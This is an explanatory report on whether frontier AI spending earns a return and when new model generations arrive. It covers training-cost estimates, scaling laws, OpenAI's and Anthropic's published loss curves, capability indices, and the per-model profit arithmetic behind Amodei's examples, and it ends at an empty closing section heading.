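# Returns on Frontier AI Spending and the Timing of New Model Generations

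## How a frontier model is built, paid for and replaced

A frontier model is an artificial intelligence model whose general capabilities are at or near the best available when it is released. The best-known families are OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Each model is a very large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by running enormous amounts of data through the network and correcting its errors. The trained model can write text, answer questions, produce software and carry out tasks on a computer. Training and running it take a great deal of calculation, known as compute and measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The chips that supply this compute are a developer's largest expense.

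The leading developers now spend tens of billions of dollars a year on compute, and a newer model often overtakes the last one within months. This report examines whether that spending earns a return and when the next model will arrive. Both questions require a basic understanding of what happens between a model's first experiments and its replacement, and of what the developer pays for along the way.

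### From first experiments to replacement

OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, is a good example because the research institute Epoch AI has estimated more of its costs than outsiders usually can.

Work on a frontier model starts well before the training run that produces it. Researchers train smaller models to test which changes to the design or data are worth making at full scale, and many of the ideas fail. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, also list synthetic data (training material that other models generate) and whole models that the company never releases as part of this work. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, worked out the development cost of four models, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Research staff pay, including company shares, made up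 29–49% of that cost, hardware 47–67%, and energy 2–6%.

Other teams meanwhile collect the training data, remove duplicates and harmful material, and convert the rest into a form the network can use. This can take a lot of human labour, particularly for labelling examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from more than 100 experts.

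The next step is pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of data. It occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months and produces a base model, which contains a great deal of knowledge but is not yet much use as a product. The cost is the number of chips multiplied by the hours they run and the hourly rent per chip. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI estimated that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at a rent of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Mid-range values of 60,000 chips, 120 days and $2 give 173 million chip-hours and a cost of about $350 million. The lowest values give $130 million and the highest $1.2 billion. The true cost is unlikely to be at either extreme, but it is still uncertain by a factor of several, even though this is one of the better-documented runs.

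Post-training turns the base model into a product people will pay for. Developers train the model further on chosen examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Bengio and colleagues call this stage moderately compute-intensive and highly labour-intensive, and they attribute a growing share of recent progress to it. Outsiders struggle to estimate how much compute it takes. For OpenAI's early reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering, Epoch AI could only assume that it took between 1% and 30% of the compute used for the base model.

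Developers alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specification. They also test for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. The direct costs of testing are staff time and the compute to run the model. The indirect cost can be larger, because a finished model earns nothing during testing.

For release, the developer builds the model into a system with a chat interface, web access, filters and other features. ChatGPT is one such system, and GPT-5 is one of the models that have run inside it. From this point the developer pays for inference, which means running the trained model to answer users. The cost of pretraining doesn't depend on how many people use the model, but the cost of inference rises with every request. Reasoning models raise it further because they generate so much intermediate text.

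GPT-5 followed in August 2025, less than six months after GPT-4.5. It scored higher on a range of benchmarks, including one of PhD-level science questions, though Bengio and colleagues think it likely took less compute to train. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI had previously raised training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT. A replacement therefore doesn't have to cost more than the model it replaces, or even have a new base model. One base model can also carry several product names at once, so the number of names on a price list is a poor guide to how many training runs a company has paid for. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same underlying model with different safeguards and access rules, according to the research firm Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*.

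### Four kinds of spending

Reports use "the cost of AI" to mean at least four sums, which differ by a factor of a thousand or more.

The smallest sum is the cost of the final training run, which includes pretraining and post-training and produces the released model. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues put current frontier runs at about $500 million in compute alone and expected the next generation to need $1–10 billion. When people say a model "cost" a given amount, they usually mean this sum.

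R&D compute is everything a developer spends on compute to develop models, including failed and exploratory runs. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on it in 2024, and Denain and Wu estimate that roughly a tenth of that went to final training runs. Anthropic's figure for 2025 was about $4.1 billion, according to company projections reported in the press and compiled by Epoch AI. These numbers were leaked and were partly forecasts at the time, so they are accurate to perhaps one significant figure.

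Inference cost OpenAI about $1.8 billion in 2024 and Anthropic about $2.7 billion in 2025, according to the same kinds of reports. The OpenAI figure probably excludes what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products. No equally clear figure exists for 2026. Anthropic's filings for its stock-market listing combine the costs of developing and serving models in a single line for compute and infrastructure, which was $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. As Sacra warns, gross margin (revenue minus the direct cost of serving customers, as a share of revenue) can't be derived from that line.

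A typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Amazon built a site of about that size for Anthropic at New Carlisle, and Epoch AI estimates its capital cost at about $35 billion. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the large cloud companies together were expected to spend nearly $700 billion in 2026, some of it on leases and power contracts that will supply capacity only later.

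The four costs overlap, so they should not be added together. The final training run is part of R&D compute. Developers also mostly rent their compute. OpenAI owned no significant amount in 2024, so the $5 billion it spent on R&D and the $1.8 billion it spent on inference went to a cloud company, which uses such payments to recover the cost of its buildings and chips. Adding construction costs to these payments would count the same chips twice. Construction also has a different timescale, since a gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build and can then serve several successive models, so its full cost should not be assigned to any one of them.

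Compute commitments, which are contracts to pay for future capacity, also cause confusion. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's commitments stood at about $895.4 billion in the amended filing of November 2, 2026. Of that, $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, and some of the rest runs as far as 2045, so comparing the total with one year's revenue is not very informative.

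### How fast training costs grow

Cottier and colleagues made the standard estimate in 2024. They took 45 models, each among the ten most compute-intensive at its release, and estimated the cost of each model's final training run from hardware depreciation and energy. Costs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.0 to 3.1. Using cloud rental prices for the same models gave similar growth, a factor of 2.6 a year, but costs were about twice as high on average because rental prices include the owner's margin and overheads. The $350 million given above for GPT-4.5 is based on cloud rental prices.

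That growth rate is now out of date. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard last updated on November 5, reports that training costs are growing 3.5 times a year. It also reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020, and that the compute a dollar buys has grown about 1.5 times a year since 2023. Dividing the first of these rates by the second gives cost growth of roughly 3.4 times a year, which is consistent with the reported figure.

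Poleg finds slower growth in *The price of the frontier*, which uses Epoch AI's database to track the inflation-adjusted cost of the most expensive training run to date. That cost rose about tenfold between GPT-4 in 2023 and July 2026, which is only a doubling each year. The difference may arise partly because the series omits runs with no public cost estimate, and partly because some models, like GPT-5, used less compute than their predecessors. The 3.5 figure describes the trend better, but the lower one is a reason to be cautious about projecting that trend forward.

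If training costs grow 3.5 times a year, the cost of a run rises from $500 million to $1 billion in about seven months and to $10 billion in a little under two and a half years. If costs double each year, reaching those levels takes one year and more than four years, respectively. "The next generation" in the forecast by Bengio and colleagues therefore covers anything from the next release to one several years away.

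### Proportionate, positive, or merely better

A return is proportionate when revenue grows at least as fast as spending, so that revenue per dollar spent does not fall. For revenue R and spending S in two periods of equal length, the condition is R₂/R₁ ≥ S₂/S₁.

Anthropic's filings make it possible to try this on a real company. The revenue and operating results below come from Rijo. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives the compute bill for the second quarter, and Sacra gives the bill for the third. The first-quarter bill is Sacra's nine-month total minus the bills for the other two quarters.

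| 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | about $3.4 billion | about $1.40 | –$1.7 billion |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 | +$1.0 billion |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 | –$0.6 billion |

A single quarter is a weak basis for judging returns on compute spending. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew about 1.5 times and its compute spending about 1.8 times, so revenue grew less than proportionately. But revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was 13 times that of the same months in 2025, while compute spending was only a little over 4 times as high. The third quarter was also unusual because Anthropic rented $5.0 billion of compute at short notice, at well above its long-term prices. It attributes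 the operating loss mainly to this and to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations.

A return is positive when revenue exceeds cost, whether or not revenue grows in proportion to spending. Anthropic's returns on compute were far more than proportionate in the first nine months of 2026, but it still had an operating loss of $1.26 billion. Returns can also be positive but less than proportionate. From the second quarter to the third, revenue minus compute costs rose from about $6.0 billion to $7.1 billion even as revenue per dollar of compute fell, and each extra dollar of compute came with about $1.25 of extra revenue. A company can gain from each expansion for quite some time with less than proportionate returns, but not indefinitely if revenue per dollar of compute keeps falling.

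The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Customers may pay a lot for the added capability, or hardly anything if a rival offers the same capability at a lower price.

The combined revenue of the two largest independent developers has so far kept pace with their compute spending. According to Epoch AI (2026), the annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together (the current rate of sales scaled up to a year) rose from $30 billion to $105 billion between the start of 2026 and August, a 3.5-fold increase in about eight months. Epoch AI estimates that compute spending grows about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. This comparison leaves out the cloud companies, which have their own construction costs to recover.

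### How the next release date changes the sum

Suppose a model costs $2 billion to develop, including experiments, and brings in $250 million a month after the cost of serving it. The developer recovers the $2 billion in eight months. If a better model draws its customers away after six months, the developer loses $500 million, but if that takes a year, the developer makes $1 billion from the same model at the same price and cost.

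In practice, customers leave gradually, and if the better model comes from the same developer, most of them may switch to it, so the company keeps the revenue and only the old model's returns look worse. The current model also affects the next one, which developers fund from current sales and from loans made in expectation of future sales. Anthropic announced $50 billion of infrastructure in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was under $9 billion, and Epoch AI has traced nearly all of that sum to borrowing. A developer with bills like these might want to delay its next model so that the current one can earn for longer, but that works only until a rival releases a better one.

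## Estimating what more spending buys in capability

Before paying for a larger training run, a developer can forecast fairly well how accurately the base model will predict text. Forecasting what the model will be able to do is much harder, and forecasting what customers will pay for it is harder still.

Pretraining loss measures how accurately a language model predicts text. The model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability to each token that might come next. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that the loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that did come next. The loss would be 0.69 if the model always gave the right token a probability of one half, and 1.39 if it always gave it a probability of one quarter. Researchers also call this loss log-perplexity.

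### What ten times the compute buys

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates loss to the size of the run. The simplest version uses compute alone:

L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α)

L(C) is the loss of a model trained with compute C. L∞ is the irreducible loss, which remains no matter how much compute the developer uses, because most sentences could continue in more than one way. A is a constant that depends on the data, the model's design and the units of compute. The exponent α sets how fast the reducible loss, which is the rest of the loss, shrinks as compute grows.

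*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimated α at about 0.05 from models with up to 1.5 billion weights, or parameters. With that exponent, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million times the compute, and at a constant price for compute the cost rises by the same factor. Frontier training compute has been growing about fivefold a year, which alone would cut reducible loss by about 8% a year.

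A developer also has to choose between using compute for a bigger model and using it for more data, because training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. Kaplan's team concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models at DeepMind for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and found that size and data should instead grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for ten times the compute. They traced the disagreement partly to the earlier team's use of one learning-rate schedule (the plan for making smaller corrections as training goes on) for runs of every length, which understated how well short runs could do. Most of the earlier team's models were also much smaller.

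DeepMind tested the rule by training a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as its existing model, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of data, about 20 tokens per parameter, while Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better across a wide range of tasks. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, it scored 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher. Because it was smaller, Chinchilla was also cheaper to run.

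Because of that second saving, developers now train models on far more data for their size than the Chinchilla rule recommends. According to *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026), frontier models are now up to 100 times "overtrained" by that standard, because a smaller model trained for longer needs less compute for reinforcement learning and for serving customers. Minimizing the cost of reaching a given loss therefore doesn't usually minimize a developer's total costs.

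The Chinchilla paper also put the irreducible loss, L∞, back into the formula. Kaplan's team had left it out because they saw no flattening within their range, though they expected some eventually, so their 11% strictly describes total loss. Hoffmann's team fitted one exponent for parameters (0.34) and one for tokens (0.28), which combine to about 0.15 for compute when the developer splits the budget well between them. The two fits give quite different estimates of how much loss falls as compute grows.

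| Increase in compute | Loss left, α = 0.05 (Kaplan and colleagues) | Reducible loss left, α ≈ 0.15 (Hoffmann and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 89% | 70% |
| 100 times | 79% | 49% |
| 1,000 times | 71% | 35% |
| 1 million times | 50% | 12% |

The second column shows much larger improvements, but they apply to a smaller quantity. In the DeepMind fit, reducible loss made up about an eighth of Chinchilla's total loss, so cutting it by 30% would lower the total by about 4%. If a forecast gives a percentage without saying which loss it refers to, readers can easily misjudge the improvement severalfold.

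Neither fit allows for better data or better methods, which in effect make A smaller. Patel and Han tried to measure how much each contributes by training small models on every combination of the public datasets and public training recipes of 2019 to 2025. Over those six years, better data cut the compute needed for a given benchmark score by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The gains were mostly independent, so together they cut it by a factor of about 44, or nearly two each year. The largest runs used only 10^19 FLOP, tens of thousands of times less than Chinchilla's, and Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection matters less for big models. Still, a developer that spends only on more chips misses a good part of the available improvement.

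### Why a small fall in loss can be worth a lot

An 11% cut in loss for ten times the money can be a better return than it sounds, because loss is an average per token and useful work takes many tokens. If loss falls by 0.01 on a program of 1,000 tokens, the probability the model assigns to the whole program rises by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. The average also includes many tokens that any decent model gets right, such as the end of a common phrase or a closing bracket. Once a model handles those, most further improvement has to come from tokens that require knowledge or reasoning.

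Long tasks magnify small differences in the same way. If a task has 100 steps and fails when any step fails, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes the task 37% of the time. A model that gets each step right 99.5% of the time completes it 61% of the time. These numbers are only illustrative, because real models can notice and repair some of their mistakes. But a customer who pays for completed tasks may value the second model far more than the first, even though their success rates per step differ by only half a percentage point.

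A developer planning a training run can't tell from loss which tasks will become possible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. A company can buy a fairly predictable fall in loss without knowing what products, and therefore what revenue, will result.

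### OpenAI's record of 13 base models

Developers rarely publish their models' losses. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), released by OpenAI's chief scientist on November 22, 2026, reports them for 13 base models going back to GPT-3.5 and proposes loss as a shared measure for setting safety limits. OpenAI tested all 13 on the same text, taken from its own codebase and kept out of training.

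METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, fitted two straight lines to the pretraining loss figures. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year before February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Nine months at the newer rate lowers loss about as much as five years at the older one. The ratio depends on how the lines are fitted, and METR puts it between four and ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

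Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had nearly the same loss. GPT-4.5 was much better than either and about level with GPT-5.5, released more than a year later. Steady improvement began with GPT-5.3, and the gain was very large by GPT-6.2 Astra. An unreleased OpenAI model is better still, but METR left it out of the fit.

The size of the break is uncertain. OpenAI acknowledges that it held out only a small amount of text, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may be an artefact of measurement. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and loss per token can shift when the tokens change. Mowshowitz doubts that an artefact explains the pattern, and neither the small sample nor the tokenizer change obviously accounts for a break in 2026. The test text is all code,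 which is a more likely source of distortion. A base model trained on a larger share of code could score better on this test without improving as much at anything else.

As Raschka points out, the chart plots loss against date and gives no training compute. This is its most serious gap for estimating returns, because readers can't tell whether a company bought more compute or used its compute better.

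Anthropic published its own loss curve, which begins with Claude 1, on December 4. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, notes that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable, since each company uses its own test data and units. Techkoll reports that, in METR's interpretation, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less distinctly. This difference may be partly due to the earlier years, when OpenAI's loss was fairly flat while Anthropic's kept falling.

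### Why loss began to fall faster

Larger training runs are the obvious candidate, and the scaling law allows a rough test. At least over short stretches, multiplying compute by a given factor cuts loss by about the same amount each time. For loss to fall seven times as fast, a developer must therefore complete seven such multiplications in the time one used to take. If the compute behind OpenAI's base models had already been growing fivefold a year, it would have had to start growing by a factor of 5^7, or about 78,000, each year, which is absurd. But if it had been growing by only 25% a year, the new annual growth factor would be 1.25^7, or a little under five, which is ordinary for frontier training compute.

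The evidence suggests that OpenAI had been scaling up quite slowly before 2026. The research firm SemiAnalysis describes GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o as attempts to make GPT-4 cheaper and faster rather than smarter. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that most of the industry's best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. A threefold rise over that period is about 55% a year. From that baseline, compute would have to grow about 22-fold a year to explain a sevenfold break, and a little under sixfold a year to explain a fourfold break, the low end of METR's range. Larger training runs could plausibly explain most of the break, and perhaps all of it if the true ratio is at the low end. This calculation leaves out better methods, which have the same effect as extra compute.

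In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that two years of delayed research reached OpenAI's models at about the same time. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as the result of two years of research. By many accounts, OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining during those years, while its supply of chips kept growing. Once it solved the problem, it could apply the accumulated research and then train several successively larger models on compute it already had. gw allows five to six months between Spud and GPT-6.2, which is enough for a major training run of three to four months. gw treats this as the default explanation but does not claim to have proved it.

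Delayed research and larger runs also reinforce each other. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements in training methods help little in small runs and much more in large ones. In a hypothetical example, a design multiplies efficiency by 1.1 in a small run and by four in a run 100,000 times larger. Research during two years of modest runs could therefore have looked unimpressive until OpenAI did a larger run. For the same reason, outsiders can't cleanly separate how much of the improvement came from spending and how much came from research.

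The other leading explanation is that AI systems now do enough of the research to speed it up. This would matter a great deal for forecasts, because better models would then bring the next ones sooner, and the faster rate might continue or increase. The timing doesn't fit well, though, because a base model that appeared in February 2026 must have rested largely on research and training decisions from 2025, when AI systems could do much less of that work. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarises Pachocki's own forecast, which is that AI could help bring a burst of discoveries in training methods as early as 2027, well after the break.

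If AI assistance were the main cause of the break in OpenAI's curve, Anthropic's curve should show a similar break, since its models are comparably strong. Anthropic's break is weaker, which fits better with a backlog that only OpenAI had. But Anthropic's loss also fell somewhat faster, and OpenAI's backlog can't explain that. Growing compute at both companies might explain it, and so might some help from AI. Mowshowitz takes OpenAI's figures as further evidence that progress is accelerating and will probably keep accelerating.

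The backlog and larger runs seem to best explain the sudden break at OpenAI. AI assistance probably contributed too, but less, and its share could grow. Projecting a fall of 0.156 a year very far ahead would be a mistake, because a company can use up a two-year backlog only once and can continue the larger runs only as fast as it can pay for them.

### What loss leaves out

Broader measures of capability do not show the sharp acceleration that appears in base models in 2026. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has no break at the corresponding date, and neither does the similar METR Capability Index, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) described in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The ECI is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In Epoch AI's data, the best score rose from 155.1 in December 2025 to 162.5 in June 2026,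 or about 15 points a year, close to the average of 14 since September 2024. Individual scores near the top are uncertain by about three points either way, which could hide a modest acceleration but nothing close to a sevenfold one.

An older pair of OpenAI models helps to explain the mismatch. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, yet Lorica gives their ECI scores as 127 and 149, and Epoch AI's table gives 128.8 and 147.1. The best non-reasoning models have gained about 6 points a year. At that rate, either gap would have taken at least three years to close, but o3 came out eleven months after GPT-4o. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss doesn't reflect because it is measured before that training starts.

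METR researchers built on the same point in a note of December 5, 2026, which Techkoll summarises. They suggest that models differ both in how well they predict each token and in how well they use additional output tokens to solve a problem. Benchmark scores depend on both, because the ECI and METR's index let a model write as much as it needs to. OpenAI's progress may have come mostly from better use of output in some periods and mostly from better prediction in others, so that total capability rose steadily while loss stayed flat and then dropped. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a series of notes that get less review than its full reports. The hypothesis fits the GPT-4o and o3 comparison well, but it doesn't explain why the two sources of progress would have combined to produce such a steady rise.

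Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, is the strongest critic of using loss to measure capability. His article *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published with Anthropic's loss curve, responds to Pachocki's proposal for common limits. Kaplan still calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he has three objections to using it as a limit. The first is that loss misses much of what makes models capable, since large-scale reinforcement learning at Anthropic raised ECI scores a great deal and barely changed loss. The other two, as Lorica summarises them, are that a limit on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and that they could use the time to find better ways to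 train.

The last two objections concern regulation and matter less to someone who only wants to estimate returns, but the first matters a lot. An investor who judged OpenAI by its models' loss would have seen almost no progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, even though OpenAI's best ECI score rose by nearly 30 points in that period.

The ECI is also an imperfect measure of what spending buys. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight possible growth curves on four measures of capability. Three of the measures, including the ECI, had accelerated, and the best fit was a separate line for reasoning models, roughly two to three times steeper than the line for other models. Those three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best. The fourth, a set of machine-learning problems on which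 a model gets five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, although it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Spending on reinforcement learning may buy much less in work that is hard to check automatically, which includes a good deal of paid work.

The speed-up also reached companies at different times. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a comment thread that is still being updated, separates the ECI trend by developer. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and Anthropic's only in late 2025. Many people attribute Anthropic's acceleration to AI coding agents, but nobody explained OpenAI's that way, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. nostalgebraist suspects that both accelerations came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted later. If so, each company got a one-time increase in its rate of progress from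 a new kind of spending, and another increase would require discovering another new kind.

### Why GPT-5 beat a model that used more compute

The kind of spending can matter a lot. GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, but it scores 150 on the ECI, compared with 137.6 for GPT-4.5.

Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI could improve its models much more cheaply by scaling post-training than by scaling pretraining. Until 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New reinforcement-learning techniques then made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. If a developer spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training, tripling pretraining costs an extra $400 million and tripling post-training costs an extra $4 million, so the developer would scale post-training first.

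The new techniques also let OpenAI reach a given level of performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer spending $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could cut pretraining to $20 million, which lowers the total from $202 million to $22 million. These are round numbers, and Epoch AI expected GPT-4.5's real cost to be higher. The tenfold reduction in pretraining is also a rough estimate, because it comes from limited data and varies with the benchmark.

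OpenAI could in principle have built a better model than GPT-5 by applying the same techniques to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time and the means. Reinforcement learning takes a lot of trial and error, and each trial costs more on a larger model. It also needs specially prepared data, and OpenAI may not have had enough. OpenAI was also under time pressure, because Anthropic's models had been beating its own at coding and the public had been waiting for a model called GPT-5 since 2023.

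Although GPT-5's final training run was cheaper, OpenAI's total spending on R&D compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, according to projections that Epoch AI used. That total includes the experiments that made the final run so economical. Comparing only final runs therefore overstates the savings, because some of the cost moved to those experiments.

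Whether GPT-4.5 was a failure depends on what it is compared with. Its loss was well below GPT-4's, and OpenAI didn't release a clearly better base model for over a year. Its ECI score also fits the trend for non-reasoning models. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and adding 6 points a year gives 137.9 at GPT-4.5's release, close to its actual score of 137.6. This match is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because GPT-4.5 is one of the models that define the trend and GPT-4's score is uncertain by about five points. Still, there is no sign in these results that pretraining had stopped working. Raschka interprets the whole loss record the same way.

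People who call GPT-4.5 a failure have good evidence too. It was the best non-reasoning model at release, but several cheaper approaches had already surpassed it. OpenAI's own o1 had scored 142.7 two months earlier, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released three days before GPT-4.5, scored 141.8. Within seven weeks, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 matched GPT-4.5 almost exactly. Epoch AI believes that OpenAI had probably hoped to call the model GPT-5, in which case the company must have found it disappointing. The scaling law held, but the money would have bought more capability elsewhere, which is at least as important for estimating a return.

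The advantage of post-training was bound to shrink as developers used it. Epoch AI cites one estimate that post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, spending that starts at $2 million reaches $20 million after four months, $200 million after eight and $2 billion after a year, when tripling it is no longer cheap. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that the rapid growth could not last much longer than a year, and that GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5. The sharp fall in OpenAI's loss during 2026 is what one would expect if the company had returned to larger, more expensive pretraining runs.

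## Working out whether one model earns back its cost

GPT-5 was better than GPT-4.5 and probably cheaper to train, but OpenAI could still have lost money on it. Whether it did depends on how much GPT-5 earned before OpenAI replaced it, how much it cost to serve, and how much of OpenAI's research spending should count as part of its cost. The research share affects the result most, and there is no agreed way to set it.

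### How a company can lose money on profitable models

In August 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that an AI company's losses can grow even when its models pay for themselves. He was talking to John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, on the Cheeky Pint podcast episode *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on designing AGI-pilled products*. Dubach's *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* quotes his example. A company trains a model for $100 million in 2023, and the model brings in $200 million in 2024. Each later model costs ten times as much as the one before and also brings in twice its cost a year later.

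| Year | Revenue from the last model | Training cost of the next model | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | none | $100 million | –$100 million |
| 2024 | $200 million | $1 billion | –$800 million |
| 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | –$8 billion |

Every model sold so far has made a profit, but the company's losses keep growing because each year's accounts combine the revenue from one model with the cost of a much bigger one. Amodei compares this to owning a profitable company while founding a far more expensive one.

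The example follows a general rule. Suppose the model now on sale cost C to train and earns m times that amount this year, after the cost of serving it. If training costs grow k times a year, the company spends kC on the next model in the same year, so

annual profit = mC − kC = (m − k)C

The model's own profit is (m − 1)C. A model pays for itself when m exceeds 1, but the company makes an annual profit only when m exceeds k. Amodei's imaginary company, with m at 2 and k at 10, is well inside the range where each model makes a profit but the company makes an annual loss.

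Real costs grow more slowly than tenfold a year. The cost of final training runs has been growing about 3.5-fold a year, and Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's 2026 compute budget at about $50 billion, roughly triple that of 2025. The journalist Ed Zitron obtained OpenAI's audited accounts and reported on them in Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. OpenAI spent $7.81 billion on R&D in 2024 and, according to ProPakistani's *OpenAI Suffered 8x More Losses in 2025* (2026), $19.18 billion in 2025, about 2.5 times as much. At these rates, a model has to return roughly 2.5 to 3.5 times its cost within a year for the company to make money while it expands.

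The rule assumes a year between paying for a model and earning from it. If the delay is L years, m has to exceed k^L. With costs tripling each year, the threshold is 1.7 for a delay of six months, 3 for a year and 5.2 for eighteen months. A growing company therefore gains from bringing its models to market sooner, as long as they don't also go out of date sooner.

The same rule determines whether profits from earlier models could cover the loss from one failed model. If the newest model cost C, all the earlier ones together cost about C/(k − 1) and made a profit of (m − 1)C/(k − 1), which is less than C whenever m is less than k. So in any company that loses money for Amodei's reason, one model that earned nothing would wipe out the profit from every model before it. In his example, the first two models make a combined profit of $1.1 billion and the third costs $10 billion.

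Amodei accepts that this could happen. If models stopped improving, he says, the company would take a one-time loss and return to its earlier size. If costs levelled off because models couldn't get larger, k would fall to 1 and the company would become very profitable. Dubach points out that the example also assumes customers will keep paying twice the cost of training even as that cost rises tenfold. Open models, which anyone can download and run, might match an expensive model within months and stop its developer from charging a high price for it.

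When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pressed Amodei on the argument in 2026, Amodei included the cost of serving customers, which he had set aside in the earlier example. His new imaginary model costs $1 billion to train and $1 billion to serve, and it earns $4 billion, leaving a profit of $2 billion. The next model costs $10 billion to train. Here m is 3, so the company loses $7 billion, but it would break even if training costs only tripled.

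Patel objected that a developer can't skip the next model, because without it the current one would be profitable for perhaps two months and then lose its margin to a better model. On this view, training the next model is part of the cost of selling the current one. Amodei agreed that this was a big part of running such a company, but he expects the growth in training costs to level off eventually, so that each model costs about as much as the last. Patel's objection is compatible with the claim about individual models, but it means that a high m is worth much to investors only if k falls before m does.

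Amodei also described a hypothetical company with steady spending. It spends $100 billion a year on compute, half of it on training. The other half supports $150 billion of revenue, so the company makes a $50 billion profit. More generally, such a company covers its compute bill when the share of compute spending that goes to training is smaller than its gross margin. OpenAI did not meet this condition in 2025. It spent $8.3 billion on R&D compute and about $8.8 billion on inference, according to *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026). Training and research therefore took 49% of the total, more than the reported gross margin of 33%.

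### GPT-5's four months as OpenAI's leading model

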